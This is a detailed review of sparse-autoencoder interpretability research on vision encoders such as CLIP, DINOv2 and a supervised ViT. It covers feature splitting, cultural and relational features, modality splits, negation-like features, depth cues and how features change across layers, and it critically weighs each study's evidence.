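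Features in later layers are closer to what people call scenes. Fry's examples include rain and birds among branches or foliage. The top images for the rain feature included rain gauges, so the feature may respond to the subject of rain as much as to its appearance. Daujotas lists background scenes and times of day.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a group of features for the usual surroundings of an object. The researchers looked at seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had found to be entangled with something else in the picture. For each class, they traced the prediction for a single photograph and picked out, by hand, one feature that wasn't about the object itself:

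| Class | Feature for something else in the picture |
|---|---|
| hummingbird | bird feeder |
| freight car | graffiti |
| koala | eucalyptus |
| fireboat | water jet |
| hard disc | label |
| gondola | house or river |
| racket | tennis court or player |

They then switched these features off and tested how well the model distinguished pictures of the class from pictures showing only the surroundings, such as graffiti without a freight car. The chance that a real example gets the higher score, averaged over the classes, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall ImageNet accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). Since one feature from one photograph had this effect across many others, "graffiti" and "eucalyptus" are probably fair names. In the features named "house or river" and "tennis court or player", the dictionary seems to have merged things that nearly always appear together in the training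 photographs.

Joseph and colleagues tested features for land and water backgrounds on Waterbirds, a set of composite images that place birds from one photo collection on landscapes from another. CLIP tends to use the background to decide whether a bird is a waterbird. The researchers selected features that were more active, on average, on one kind of background, and switched them off in one layer at a time. In the best layer, the third, accuracy on the group of images CLIP handled worst rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. The published percentages fit a group of 642 images, so the gain is 14 images. The researchers also picked the best of several dictionaries for each layer. In seven of the twelve layers, accuracy on that group didn't change at all. Under a looser rule that allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4 points, accuracy on the worst group rose to 36.6%.

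CLIP's dictionaries contain features for land and water, as the top images clearly show, but switching them off removes little of the background's influence, which probably reaches the output through many features at once. The researchers suspect that diffuse properties such as land and water mix with other features in later layers and are easiest to separate in early ones. Some of their dictionaries were also trained on Waterbirds itself, and a dictionary is more likely to learn features for land and water when those are the main difference between its training images.

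### Dog, terrier or border terrier?

A photograph of a border terrier could activate a feature for dogs, for terriers or for border terriers, depending partly on the size of the dictionary. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

Suppose CLIP represents every dog with a shared "dog" direction at strength 4, plus a perpendicular direction for its breed at strength 3. A dictionary could represent a border terrier with two features, with activations of 4 and 3. Or it could use a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions, with an activation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. Both options reconstruct the token perfectly. But an L1 penalty grows with the total activation, which is 7 for the two features and 5 for the single one, so training favors the single feature. Training a TopK dictionary also tends to favor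 it, because it leaves a slot free for another feature. If there are enough entries for every breed, the dictionary may end up with no "dog" feature that fires on border terriers, even though the encoder has a "dog" direction. If there are too few entries, a general "dog" feature is the best available option.

Real dictionaries fall somewhere in between. Fry's, with 65,536 entries, had a border terrier feature as well as mixed-breed dog features. The dictionaries behind the 6,600 annotated features were much smaller. The feature numbers for the supervised ViT go only slightly above 3,000, so the object features in these dictionaries are probably broader on average.

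A dictionary's features depend on its sparsity as well as its size. In a later dictionary with 81,920 entries, trained on 5 million web images, Daujotas found hundreds of active features per image, including several similar ones for cats and several for patterns. He concluded that the similar features weren't duplicates, because each covered a particular nuance of the subject. In sparser dictionaries, the features were more generic and reconstructed the image's embedding less accurately. He judged the features by looking at samples, since he knew of no good measure of interpretability.

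This is probably consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the pressure for sparsity produces narrower features, because a dog has only one breed, while its pose, coat and lighting can combine freely. Ten poses, ten coats and ten kinds of light make 1,000 combinations, and no dictionary has room for an entry for each combination of every subject. A dictionary has to use several nuance features together or one general feature.

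One of Daujotas's readers noticed that the animal he had called a tiger in a demonstration was a leopard. The pictures generated from the features for that animal were spotted or black and never striped, so the features were more specific than his label.

A general feature isn't necessarily a bad one, since a feature for "cat" still responds to a single kind of thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that sparsity and a large number of dictionary entries did the most to make each feature respond to only one kind of thing.

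Some researchers have tried to get several levels of detail from one dictionary. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a Matryoshka dictionary, named after the nested Russian dolls, on CLIP's final embedding. During training it rebuilds each embedding several times, using the 2 strongest features, then the 4 strongest, then 8, and so on in powers of two. The loss adds up all the errors:

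$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \|x - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2$$

Here *x̂*<sub>i</sub> is the reconstruction from the top 2<sup>i</sup> features, and *α*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. One variant weights all the reconstructions equally, and another gives more weight to those that use fewer features. On ImageNet, the second variant left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17% for a TopK dictionary with *k* = 64. But about 17% of its entries were active, which is more features per image than there are numbers in the embedding, so only the reconstructions that use fewer features are useful as descriptions.

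Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that those shorter versions capture high-level concepts and that the longer ones add fine detail. Their loss doesn't require this, because it rewards whichever few features rebuild the embedding best, and in the example above that would be "border terrier", not "dog". The Matryoshka dictionaries that Han and colleagues used are under more pressure to learn broad concepts, because their first block of entries is too small to hold 118 breeds. Zaigrajew and colleagues named their features with CLIP's text encoder and confirmed more than 120 concepts. Their smallest dictionary had 4,096 entries, so only a small fraction of the features have a confirmed name.

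Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether features match the levels of a class hierarchy. They trained a dictionary on the class token of each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 model and noted which ImageNet classes activated each feature. Then they found the smallest WordNet group containing all those classes and computed the feature's coverage, the share of the group's ImageNet classes that activate it. For example, ImageNet has five classes of sharks and rays, so a feature that fires on all five and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also fires on goldfish, the smallest group becomes "fish", with 16 classes, and coverage drops to 6/16, or 0.375. The researchers point out that one stray class can therefore sharply lower the score of an otherwise coherent feature.

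Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's own 61,440 neurons. In layer 36, 90 features each exactly matched a group of two or more classes, such as sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments or warships. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so the match with WordNet is interesting, although ImageNet influenced the choice of its training images.

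But 90 is under 1% of that layer's 12,288 entries, and some of the groups are tiny, such as whales, which in ImageNet include only the grey whale and the killer whale. The test shows only that some features correspond to groups, not that a dictionary contains "dog", "terrier" and "border terrier" together. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found a similar fit in CLIP, where the features formed hierarchies that aligned well with the biological classification used by iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

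## Do the dictionaries hold features for style, period, place, relation or absence?

Fry's dictionary has features for France, the 1950s and Doctor Who, none of which is an ImageNet class. He trained it on the class token at a late layer of a CLIP ViT-L, because he wanted features that describe whole pictures in fairly abstract terms. On average, about 26 features are active for each picture.

### Countries, decades and films

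The pictures that most strongly activate the France feature have little in common visually. They include the national football team's kit and a Rafale fighter jet, and Fry suggests using an image search to confirm that they all show something French. The top images for Turkey include a yellow Turkish school bus. Those for Italy include some Italian writing and a dog photograph watermarked with a web address ending in ".it", so text in an image may help activate a place feature.

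Two of Fry's features concern periods, the First World War and the 1950s. The First World War feature is strong on a biplane and on the ocean liner *Kronprinzessin Cecilie*. Three more features concern Harry Potter, Disney and Doctor Who. The Doctor Who images include a penguin in the long scarf that Tom Baker wore in the series. Fry also found a feature for museum exhibits. Like his taxidermy feature, it concerns how things are kept or displayed more than what they are.

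These grids are hard to explain by chance. If one ImageNet photograph in fifty were recognisably French, sixteen photographs picked at random would all be French about once in 10<sup>27</sup> tries, so even a search through 65,536 features would be very unlikely to find such a grid by luck. The bigger worry is that a viewer who already has "Italy" in mind will interpret the theme loosely enough to make every picture fit. The dog counts as Italian only because of its watermark, and some of the top images for Italy and Harry Potter have no clear link to the theme.

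Fry describes these as a small selection of his favourites, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are. None of the four features he checked with generated images (tennis, border terriers, mushrooms, and birds among branches) concerns a place, a period or a film. His web app includes a game in which players guess a picture from its active features alone. This is a fairer test because the features aren't chosen for being interesting, but Fry didn't publish a success rate.

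### Relations, numbers and moods

Some of Fry's features seem to describe how things in a picture relate to one another. He names one for mothers with babies, one for animals eating other animals, and one for repeated identical animals or people. Daujotas's much larger library has features for emotions, quantities, human relationships, political activity, organisations, pairs and groups of people.

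A grid of top images is weaker evidence for a relation than for an object. If all sixteen pictures show one animal eating another, the feature could track the eating, but it could also track a predator and its prey in the same frame, or an animal with its head down over something red. To separate these, a researcher would need pictures of the same two animals standing apart, and neither Fry nor Daujotas reports such a check.

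Daujotas's template pictures, each generated with one feature added, are better evidence. His examples include "being held" and "three of something". Because the template stays the same, the added feature must have caused the change, so at least one direction in the embedding reliably makes the generator draw three of something. The edits don't show whether CLIP uses the same direction when it compares a photograph of three apples with a caption.

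Daujotas used Google's Gemini model to label the features, giving it each feature's top images and the edited template picture. A human reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great explanations. Features about people may be especially hard to label well. One reader who browsed the library found a feature that seemed to respond to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses. Gemini had labelled it "Harmful stereotypes", which is a judgement about the pictures rather than a description of what they have in common.

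### Do captions produce these features?

There is good reason to expect such features in CLIP's dictionaries, because CLIP's training rewards anything that helps to pick the right caption out of thousands, and captions mention countries, decades and film titles. A football shirt and a fighter jet look nothing alike, but the word "French" could appear in the captions of both. An encoder trained only on images has no such link to learn from.

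*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with DINOv2 on this point. The team trained a dictionary of 24,576 features for each encoder on ImageNet, using patch tokens from the eleventh layer of a Base-size model. To find a feature, they marked some patches in a picture, summed each feature's activation over those patches, and took the feature with the highest total. They then looked at the images that activated it most strongly overall.

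| Idea | CLIP feature responds to | CLIP feature doesn't respond to | Closest DINOv2 feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro, the flag, the pavement pattern at Copacabana | Machu Picchu, the Argentine flag | responds to Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet images show lamps |
| Germany | the Brandenburg Gate, national team uniforms, Oktoberfest | other European landmarks and sports events | none found |
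| Accident | car and plane crashes, cartoon crashes, damaged metal | not reported | misses some of the crashes, and its top ImageNet images don't show crashes |

The near misses are stronger evidence than a grid of top images, because a feature for South America in general would probably respond to Machu Picchu, and a feature for flags would respond to Argentina's. Stevens and colleagues did not find an equivalent of CLIP's accident feature in DINOv2. They found DINOv2 features for visual signs of an accident, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but no single feature that also covers a drawing of a crash. They suggest that training on captions leads CLIP to group pictures that look different but mean the same thing.

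The difference between the two dictionaries is probably real, but the comparison is weaker evidence that captions caused it. Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand and published examples, not a count, so it's unclear how many of CLIP's 24,576 features resemble the one for Brazil. Failing to find a Brazil feature in one DINOv2 dictionary doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the concept, especially since the dictionary covers only patches and a country is a property of a whole picture. The encoders' training images also differ, because Oquab and colleagues mostly selected images for DINOv2 that resembled curated collections. If those collections contain few pictures of carnivals and football crowds, DINOv2 might have no Brazil feature even if it had been trained with captions. To isolate the effect of captions, researchers would have to train two encoders on the same images, one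 with captions and one without.

Qin and colleagues could watch features form, because their Sparse CLIP builds sparsity into the training itself. They inspected the same numbered features at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. One feature began as "goatee", became "Ryan Gosling" and ended as "David Beckham". Another went from football players in general to Lionel Messi. Both narrowed from a visible attribute to one person, whose name was available only in the text. A third feature first responded to red fruit and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose as well as the hips. The plant's flower and fruit look quite different, so the text may well have connected them.

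Qin and colleagues chose these few trajectories as illustrations, and they leave open whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise. Their model also differs from ordinary CLIP. They do report that many other geographical features share the "British" feature's preference for the names of cities. This fits the idea that captions shape these features, since a caption is more likely to include the place where someone took a picture than the word "British".

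### Features for pictures and features for words

If captions produce CLIP's cultural features, a dictionary trained on both halves of CLIP might be expected to have one feature that responds to a photograph of a surfboard and to the word "surfboard". Mostly it doesn't. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries on 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They did this for four models trained on images and text: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each feature they computed a modality score:

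$$m_i = \frac{\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar z_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

The two terms are the feature's average activation on images and on text. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that both do equally. In all four models the scores cluster at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its average activation, nearly all the weight fell on features that respond to only one modality. This result covers whole dictionaries, so it is much firmer than anything known about the country and film features.

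Some features activate for only one modality, partly because image embeddings are, on average, closer to one another than to text embeddings. Some features therefore point along the gap between the two groups and only indicate whether an embedding comes from an image or text. But when Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier to separate images from text, a substantial number scored close to 50%, which is chance. Features with these directions can still activate for only one modality.

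Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the selection step in the dictionary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "surfboard" direction gives a score of 0.30 to a photograph of surfers and 0.26 to its caption, and that a feature needs at least 0.28 for the dictionary to keep it. The photograph then activates the feature and the caption doesn't. If captions consistently score a little lower, the feature looks like an image-only feature, although its direction fits the caption almost as well. The caption's "surfboard" content has to go into another feature with a similar direction.

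The matching still works, as a little algebra shows. If an image is rebuilt as a sum of features with activations *z* and its caption as a sum with activations *t*, their similarity is

$$\hat{x} \cdot \hat{y} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, t_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where *d*<sub>i</sub> and *d*<sub>j</sub> are the directions of features *i* and *j*. An image-only feature and a text-only feature can therefore raise the similarity together, provided their directions are close. Papadimitriou and colleagues average each term of this sum over matching pairs and call the result the bridge score. One visual feature for surfboards had high bridge scores with a whole cluster of text features for related descriptions. In a summary of the work, Papadimitriou and colleagues also mention links of this many-to-many kind for "red bus" and "wooden texture".

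In Sparse CLIP, each feature is one non-negative entry of the embedding, so the similarity between an image and its caption has no terms with *i* ≠ *j*. The two can only be similar if they activate the same features, and training encourages them to do so. Qin and colleagues applied the same modality score and found that most of their features respond to both images and text, and already did after 1% of training. Learning with captions therefore doesn't by itself produce the split seen in ordinary CLIP, which depends on fitting the dictionary after training.

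Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that rarely used features are much less stable across training runs than heavily used ones. They trained five dictionaries of 4,096 features on SigLIP 2 from different random starting points, then matched the features of each pair of runs as well as possible. The mean cosine similarity was 0.16 for all features but 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used, which carry about 99% of the total activation. The stable features include "red" and "two women", and the rarely used ones include "yaks" and "valentines day hearts". The Doctor Who feature is probably also rarely used, so repeating Fry's training on the same CLIP model might not produce it again.

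### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Among DINOv2's features, one family comes closest to representing absence. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on a Base-size DINOv2 with register tokens, allowing about eight active features per token. They asked which features matter most when a simple linear classifier reads ImageNet classes from the tokens. If *w*<sub>c</sub> holds the classifier's weights for class *c*, the importance of feature *i* is

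$$\text{importance}_{i,c} = \bar z_i \,(d_i \cdot w_c)$$

Features are ranked for each class by their average activation multiplied by how much their direction raises the class's score. Across a wide range of classes, such as rabbits, foxes and cats, the top few features reportedly include the expected objects and parts, along with one named "Elsewhere". In a picture of a rabbit, the Elsewhere feature is active on the grass, the sky and everything else around the rabbit, but not on the rabbit itself.

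The feature fires on the background of a picture but not on the animal in it. An ordinary background feature would look the same on a single heatmap, so Fel and colleagues tested which parts of the picture influence the feature. For each explanation, they hid random parts of the picture 8,000 times and recorded the feature's activation each time. They measured a patch's influence as the average activation over the trials in which that patch was visible. The animal was consistently the most influential region, and removing it made the feature disappear from the background. Fel and colleagues describe the feature's meaning as "not the object, but the object exists" and call it a learned negation.

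The masking test is good evidence that these features depend on the animal, but weaker evidence that they represent negation, because a simpler explanation also fits. The feature may mean "there is a rabbit in this picture", with attention having spread that information to every patch. Patches on the rabbit also have to represent ears, fur and paws, and with only about eight active features per token, these more specific features could push out the general one. The dictionary's limit on active features would then leave a rabbit-shaped hole in the heatmap, even if nothing in DINOv2 represented "not here". The masking test would give the same result in both cases. Checking whether the feature's direction is still present in the tokens on the rabbit, before the dictionary discards the weaker scores, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

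Elsewhere features rank high because importance depends on a feature's average activation, and so on the area it covers. This DINOv2 model has 256 patches per picture. If a rabbit covers 60 of them, an "ear and fur" feature with strength 2 on all 60 adds up to 120, while an Elsewhere feature with strength 1 on the other 196 adds up to 196. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence over the background helps the classifier, which reads an average over the patches and would still have some evidence if part of the animal were hidden. That is plausible, but the masking test measures what activates the feature, not whether the feature helps the classifier.

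None of these is a feature for a missing thing, such as "a street with no people". The closest are the few pairs of features Fel and colleagues found whose directions are almost exactly opposite, including vertical and horizontal lines, and white and black shirts. A dictionary needs two entries for such a pair because activations can't go below zero. A picture without any shirt activates neither shirt feature, so the black-shirt feature doesn't detect the absence of a white shirt.

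### Depth, edges and style without captions

DINOv2 was trained without captions or depth measurements, yet a linear readout from its tokens estimates depth fairly well. To find out why, Fel and colleagues took the 100 features that matter most to such a readout and altered pictures in five ways: a local median filter that suppresses shadows, an overall blur, a high-pass filter that keeps fine lines, a soft enhancement of edges, and a geometric warp that distorts perspective. They recorded how each feature's activation changed and plotted features with similar responses close together, which showed three groups.

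| Group | Alterations that change its activation most | What its top pictures suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | warping, high-pass filtering | lines that converge in the distance |
| Shadow | median filtering | soft gradients of light and cast shadows |
| Change of detail | blurring, median filtering | sharp regions next to smooth ones |

These groups match cues that people use to judge depth with one eye. The evidence is better than for most unusual features, since the researchers selected the features by a formula and tested them by changing the pictures. But many of the features responded to several alterations at once, and median filtering affects two of the three groups. The names also came partly from looking at the pictures that activated the features most. A feature that responds to sharp detail next to blur is useful for estimating depth, but it could also help tell a subject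 from its background, so "depth feature" may describe how it is used better than what it represents.

In a similar ranking for segmentation, the task of assigning every patch to a kind of object or surface, the most important features were more uniform. All of the top 50 were active along the outlines of things such as animal ears, towers or sea urchin spines. The features most important to segmentation also have more similar directions than randomly chosen ones. So DINOv2 seems to record the presence of a boundary largely separately from what the boundary belongs to.

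Features for style don't appear to require training on captions either. Hundreds of features in this dictionary are active only on register tokens, and the examples Fel and colleagues present respond to lighting, motion blur, artistic distortion, wide-angle lenses and caustics (the bright patterns that light makes after passing through water or glass). They counted these features over 1.4 million images but described only selected examples, so the share that concerns style is unknown. CLIP also represents more about style than its dictionaries capture. Daujotas found that pictures generated from his dictionary's reconstructions often lost some of their aesthetic qualities, and to recover them he had to add back what the dictionary had failed to reconstruct.

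An earlier dictionary by Fel's group has stranger features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) keeps each feature's direction close to a weighted average of real tokens, which makes repeated training runs agree much more. Among 16,000 DINOv2 features, the researchers point out one that responds to the shadows of dogs, one that follows the edges of petals, and a cluster of features for "underneath". They suggested that the shadow feature might help with depth. Later tests on altered pictures make that more likely for shadow features in general, though not for this one in particular.

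Another of these features responds to barbers but not to their clients. If that description is right, DINOv2 distinguishes two social roles despite being trained without text, which would be evidence against the idea that such concepts need captions. But the description rests on a few chosen pictures, and in most photographs of a haircut the barber is also the person standing with raised arms and something in one hand. A photograph of a barber sitting in the client's chair would help show whether the feature responds to the role or the pose.

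## How do the features change from the first layer to the last?

Most of the features described so far come from the last few layers of an encoder, where researchers have trained most of their dictionaries. The best evidence on the earlier layers comes from the 6,600 annotated features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. In the supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, the first layers mostly hold lines, colours and other small patterns. Object parts appear in the middle layers, and whole objects and broader themes become common in the late ones. Layer numbers in this section start from zero, as in most of the papers, so a 12-layer model has layers 0 to 11. The annotators covered layers 0 to 10.

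### From single patches to whole objects

The L-shaped corner feature in layer 0 of the supervised ViT misses any corner that is split between patches, so it detects corners poorly in ordinary photographs. An 8-by-8-pixel corner placed at random on a grid of 16-pixel patches fits inside one patch at 9 of the 16 possible horizontal offsets and 9 of the 16 vertical ones, or 32% of positions. In the other 68%, the grid cuts the corner, and each piece may look like an ordinary straight line. Layer 0 has only one round of attention, which apparently isn't enough to combine the pieces.

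By layer 5, features can draw on much more of the image. One responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal, though these look quite different. A patch of forehead often shows only fur, so the feature probably depends on information that attention has brought in from other patches, such as those with the eyes and ears. Some middle-layer features are harder to name, which may be why raters gave these layers lower scores. Features for a fixed position in the image also become more diffuse with depth.

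The researchers traced how features build on one another. For one picture and its correct class, they took the features in layer 10 with the most influence on the class score, then the features in layer 9 with the most influence on those, and so on back to layer 0. They estimated the influence of a feature *u* through a later feature *d* as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u')$$

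where *m* is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and *u'* is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The product is roughly how much the score would fall if *u* dropped to its median and only *d* passed on the effect. Keeping the top three features in each layer gave sequences like these:

| Layers | Granny Smith apple (supervised ViT) | Tabby cat (supervised ViT) | Hare (DINOv2) | Mobile phone (CLIP) |
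|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | green | fur texture, whiskers | eye as a texture or shape, fur | none named |
| 3–5 | green | whiskers | "animal eye", body | uniform blue |
| 6–8 | round shape, then round fruit | whiskers, cat's eye | areas around the eye | keypad, buttons, time display |
| 9–10 | Granny Smith | cat's face, stripes, then tabby cat | snout, whiskers, hare's face | communication device |

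The order from simple to abstract features isn't strict. The cat's whiskers appear in layer 2, before the apple's round shape in layer 6, perhaps because whiskers are thin lines visible within a single patch. In the hare, a general "animal eye" feature appears before separate features for the areas around the eye, so a later feature can be more detailed rather than more abstract. Each example comes from a single picture chosen as an illustration.

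Many features also persist from one layer to the next. The residual stream should allow this, since each layer only adds to a token. For each feature in the apple example, the researchers found the most similar direction among the next layer's features, and the feature with that direction was always one of the traced features too. The several "green" features are therefore probably one direction that the network carries forward.

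Other features seem to combine earlier ones. Two features in layer 3 feed one feature in layer 4 about equally. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with that feature's direction, and the sum of the two has a similarity of 0.62. The two directions are therefore almost at right angles, so each contributes something different. But another layer-3 feature matches the layer-4 feature better on its own, at 0.68, so the evidence for a combination is modest.

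A broader test compared pairs of pictures by taking the 100 most influential features per layer for each picture and measuring how much the two lists overlapped beyond what chance would produce. In all three encoders, the overlap between pictures of the same class grew in the later layers, while pictures of different classes overlapped little in any layer. Some of this growth comes from the method, because both pictures in a pair are scored against the same class, so near the output any feature that raises that class's score tends to appear in both lists.

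In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the same progression in a larger encoder, a 24-layer CLIP ViT-L. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22, and describe colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle and scenes in the deep ones. They used layer 18 for their case studies because its features matched objects especially well, so object features are still prominent about three-quarters of the way through. When they showed the model the well-known drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, features for both animals were active in that layer.

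*VisualScratchpad* also reports that the progression agrees with earlier work on PatchSAE, for which Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries on several layers of the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. This description adds less than a second annotation study would, because it rests on example images, not on counts, and the two projects share a first author and a training method. It does suggest that the pattern isn't limited to 12-layer models or to TopK dictionaries, since the *VisualScratchpad* dictionaries used the L1 penalty.

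### Curve detectors

The test with drawn curves, which confirmed that several features in layer 2 of the supervised ViT are curve detectors, gives a closer look at one kind of early feature. Every patch of the synthetic images contained a curve. For feature *i* and angle θ, the researchers computed

$$r_i(\theta) = \max_{\text{images with angle } \theta} \; \max_{p} \; z_{i,p}$$

where *z*<sub>i,p</sub> is the activation of the feature on patch *p*. Plotting this value against the angle gives a radial tuning curve. A feature that ignored the angle would give the same value all the way round, while each curve detector responded to its own angle. If somebody turned the picture by 90 degrees, a different detector should respond to the same curve. The researchers call this a form of rotational equivariance.

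Taking the maximum makes the test strict about angle, because even a single strong response at the wrong angle would show up in the plot. But it hides how sharply a curve has to bend to activate the feature, since a feature that responds to only one degree of bend can produce the same plot as one that responds to all of them. The images also contain only curves, so the plot can't show whether a feature responds just as strongly to a straight line or a corner.

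Radial tuning curves come from research on InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network that classifies images. It slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a curve anywhere in it. Researchers had already found curve detectors in InceptionV1 and worked out that the network builds them from line detectors, which it builds from contrast detectors.

The supervised ViT appears to do something very similar. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces a layer-3 feature for the upper half of a curve by replacing the class score in the influence formula with that feature's activation. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, and line detectors feed a curve detector in layer 2. Curve and line detectors combine into the more complex curve feature in layer 3. The traced examples from CLIP and DINOv2 also show lines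 at different angles combining into curves.

The simplest explanation for why such different designs arrive at the same steps is that photographs contain a lot of curves and lines are a good way to find them. The match has limits, though, because early ViT features are more closely tied to single patches than early convolutional ones. The synthetic curves also each fit inside a patch, so the test doesn't show how the detectors respond to a curve that crosses several patches, as the outline of most objects would.

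The convolutional side of the comparison isn't complete either. Joseph and colleagues note that Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that earlier work had missed. Examining neurons one by one can miss features, even in a closely studied network.

### How many features does each layer need?

A dictionary has to be larger in some layers than in others to capture the same share of the signal. The annotation team trained dictionaries of many sizes on every layer and kept one per layer that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. To compare the layers, they fitted a formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for language models:

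$$L(f,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_f \log f + \gamma \log k \log f} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

*L* is the reconstruction error, *f* the number of dictionary entries and *k* the number of features active on each token. The Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second depends only on *k*, so adding entries cannot bring the error below it. The formula explained at least 99% of the variation in error, so the researchers could use it to calculate which combinations of *f* and *k* give an error of 15%.

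Deeper layers generally need more dictionary entries, more active features per token, or both, which the researchers take as a sign that these layers hold more complex information. The feature numbers in their examples give a rough idea of the dictionary sizes. In the supervised ViT, the highest number is 658 in layers 0 to 2, 1,438 in layers 3 to 5, 3,063 in layers 6 to 9 and 1,534 in layer 10. These would fit dictionaries of 768, 1,536, 3,072 and 1,536 entries, or one, two, four and two times the length of the token. The feature numbers in the CLIP and DINOv2 examples never go above 1,531.

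If those sizes are right, some of the narrowness of late features may come from the larger dictionaries. A dictionary with 3,072 entries has more room than one with 768 for narrow features, such as one that responds only to Granny Smith apples. The simplicity of features in the first layers is harder to explain by dictionary size, because a layer-0 token has had little chance to take in anything beyond its own patch.

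The last two layers break the trend and need fewer features. The researchers tentatively suggest that these layers hold less complex information because they are close to the output. This is plausible for the supervised ViT and CLIP, whose final output depends only on the class token. After layer 10, a patch token can affect the result only by passing information to the class token in the one remaining layer, so keeping local detail in the patch tokens is of little use. The argument is weaker for DINOv2, whose patch tokens have their own training target.

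The share of variance explained did not change steadily with depth in Joseph and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, which had the same size and the same number of active features in every layer. It was 83% in layer 1, 68% in layer 2, 70% in layer 3, 80% in layer 4, 69% in layer 5, and between 78% and 83% in all later layers. By this measure, the late layers were no harder to reconstruct than the early ones. The 11-point drop from layer 4 to layer 5 probably has more to do with how well each training run went than with CLIP.

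Their L1 dictionaries, trained on what the MLP adds in each layer, better match the trend the annotation team found. At the same penalty, the layer 0 dictionary had 57 active features per token and explained 89% of the variance, while the layer 5 dictionary had 368 and explained 77%. But these results stop at layer 5. An L1 penalty also has less effect where the vectors are longer, so the counts aren't strictly comparable across layers.

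How evenly the network uses its features also changes with depth. In all three encoders, features that fire often also tend to fire strongly. In many of the middle layers, the annotation team found two groups of features, one that fires often and strongly and another that fires rarely and weakly. They interpret the frequent features as consistently informative and the rare ones as specialised.

### Removing a cue at different depths

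Joseph and colleagues' test with land and water backgrounds also gives indirect evidence about depth, because it shows in which layers switching features off helped most. They repeated the test on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where CLIP has to label each face as male or female. CLIP relies partly on blond hair, so it does badly on faces whose hair colour is misleading. This time they switched off the features that were more active on blond than on non-blond pictures, and chose the minimum difference using a separate validation set.

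The table gives CLIP's accuracy, in per cent, on the group it handled worst, using the best dictionary for each layer. The strict rule selected features that improved both overall and worst-group accuracy, while the loose rule allowed slightly lower accuracy on the other groups. Unmodified CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 77.8% for hair and 22.4% for background.

| Layer | Hair, strict | Hair, loose | Background, strict | Background, loose |
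|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 82.8 | **24.6** | 24.6 |
| 3 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.7 | **36.6** |
| 6 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| 7 | **81.1** | 84.4 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| 8 | **81.1** | 85.6 | 22.4 | 24.9 |
| 9 | 79.4 | **86.7** | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
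| 11 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 22.4 | 23.8 |

Under the strict rule, the gains are tiny. The hair percentages are consistent with a group of 180 pictures, so the gain over the unchanged model was six more correct pictures at the best layers, 7 and 8, five at layer 11, and two at the worst layers. A difference of one picture is far too small to show that hair colour is easier to find in layer 7 than in layer 11, especially since the researchers picked the best of up to five dictionaries for each layer. The background gain in layer 2 is the 14 pictures mentioned earlier.

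The loose rule gives clearer results. For hair, the three largest gains are in layers 7 to 9, including 16 pictures in layer 9. For background, the gain is 91 pictures in layer 5 but has nearly disappeared by layer 9. Random features changed the hair results by at most two pictures, so the selected features carry the hair cue.

Joseph and colleagues suspect that diffuse backgrounds are easiest to isolate in early layers, and suggest that a localised feature such as blond hair may be easier to isolate in later ones. The rough results fit both this idea and the general progression, since "blond hair" combines a colour with a part. But the comparison covers only two cues, from two datasets, and the background test started from a much lower accuracy, which left more room for improvement. The hair results also vary little across layers, with layer 3 doing as well as layer 11.

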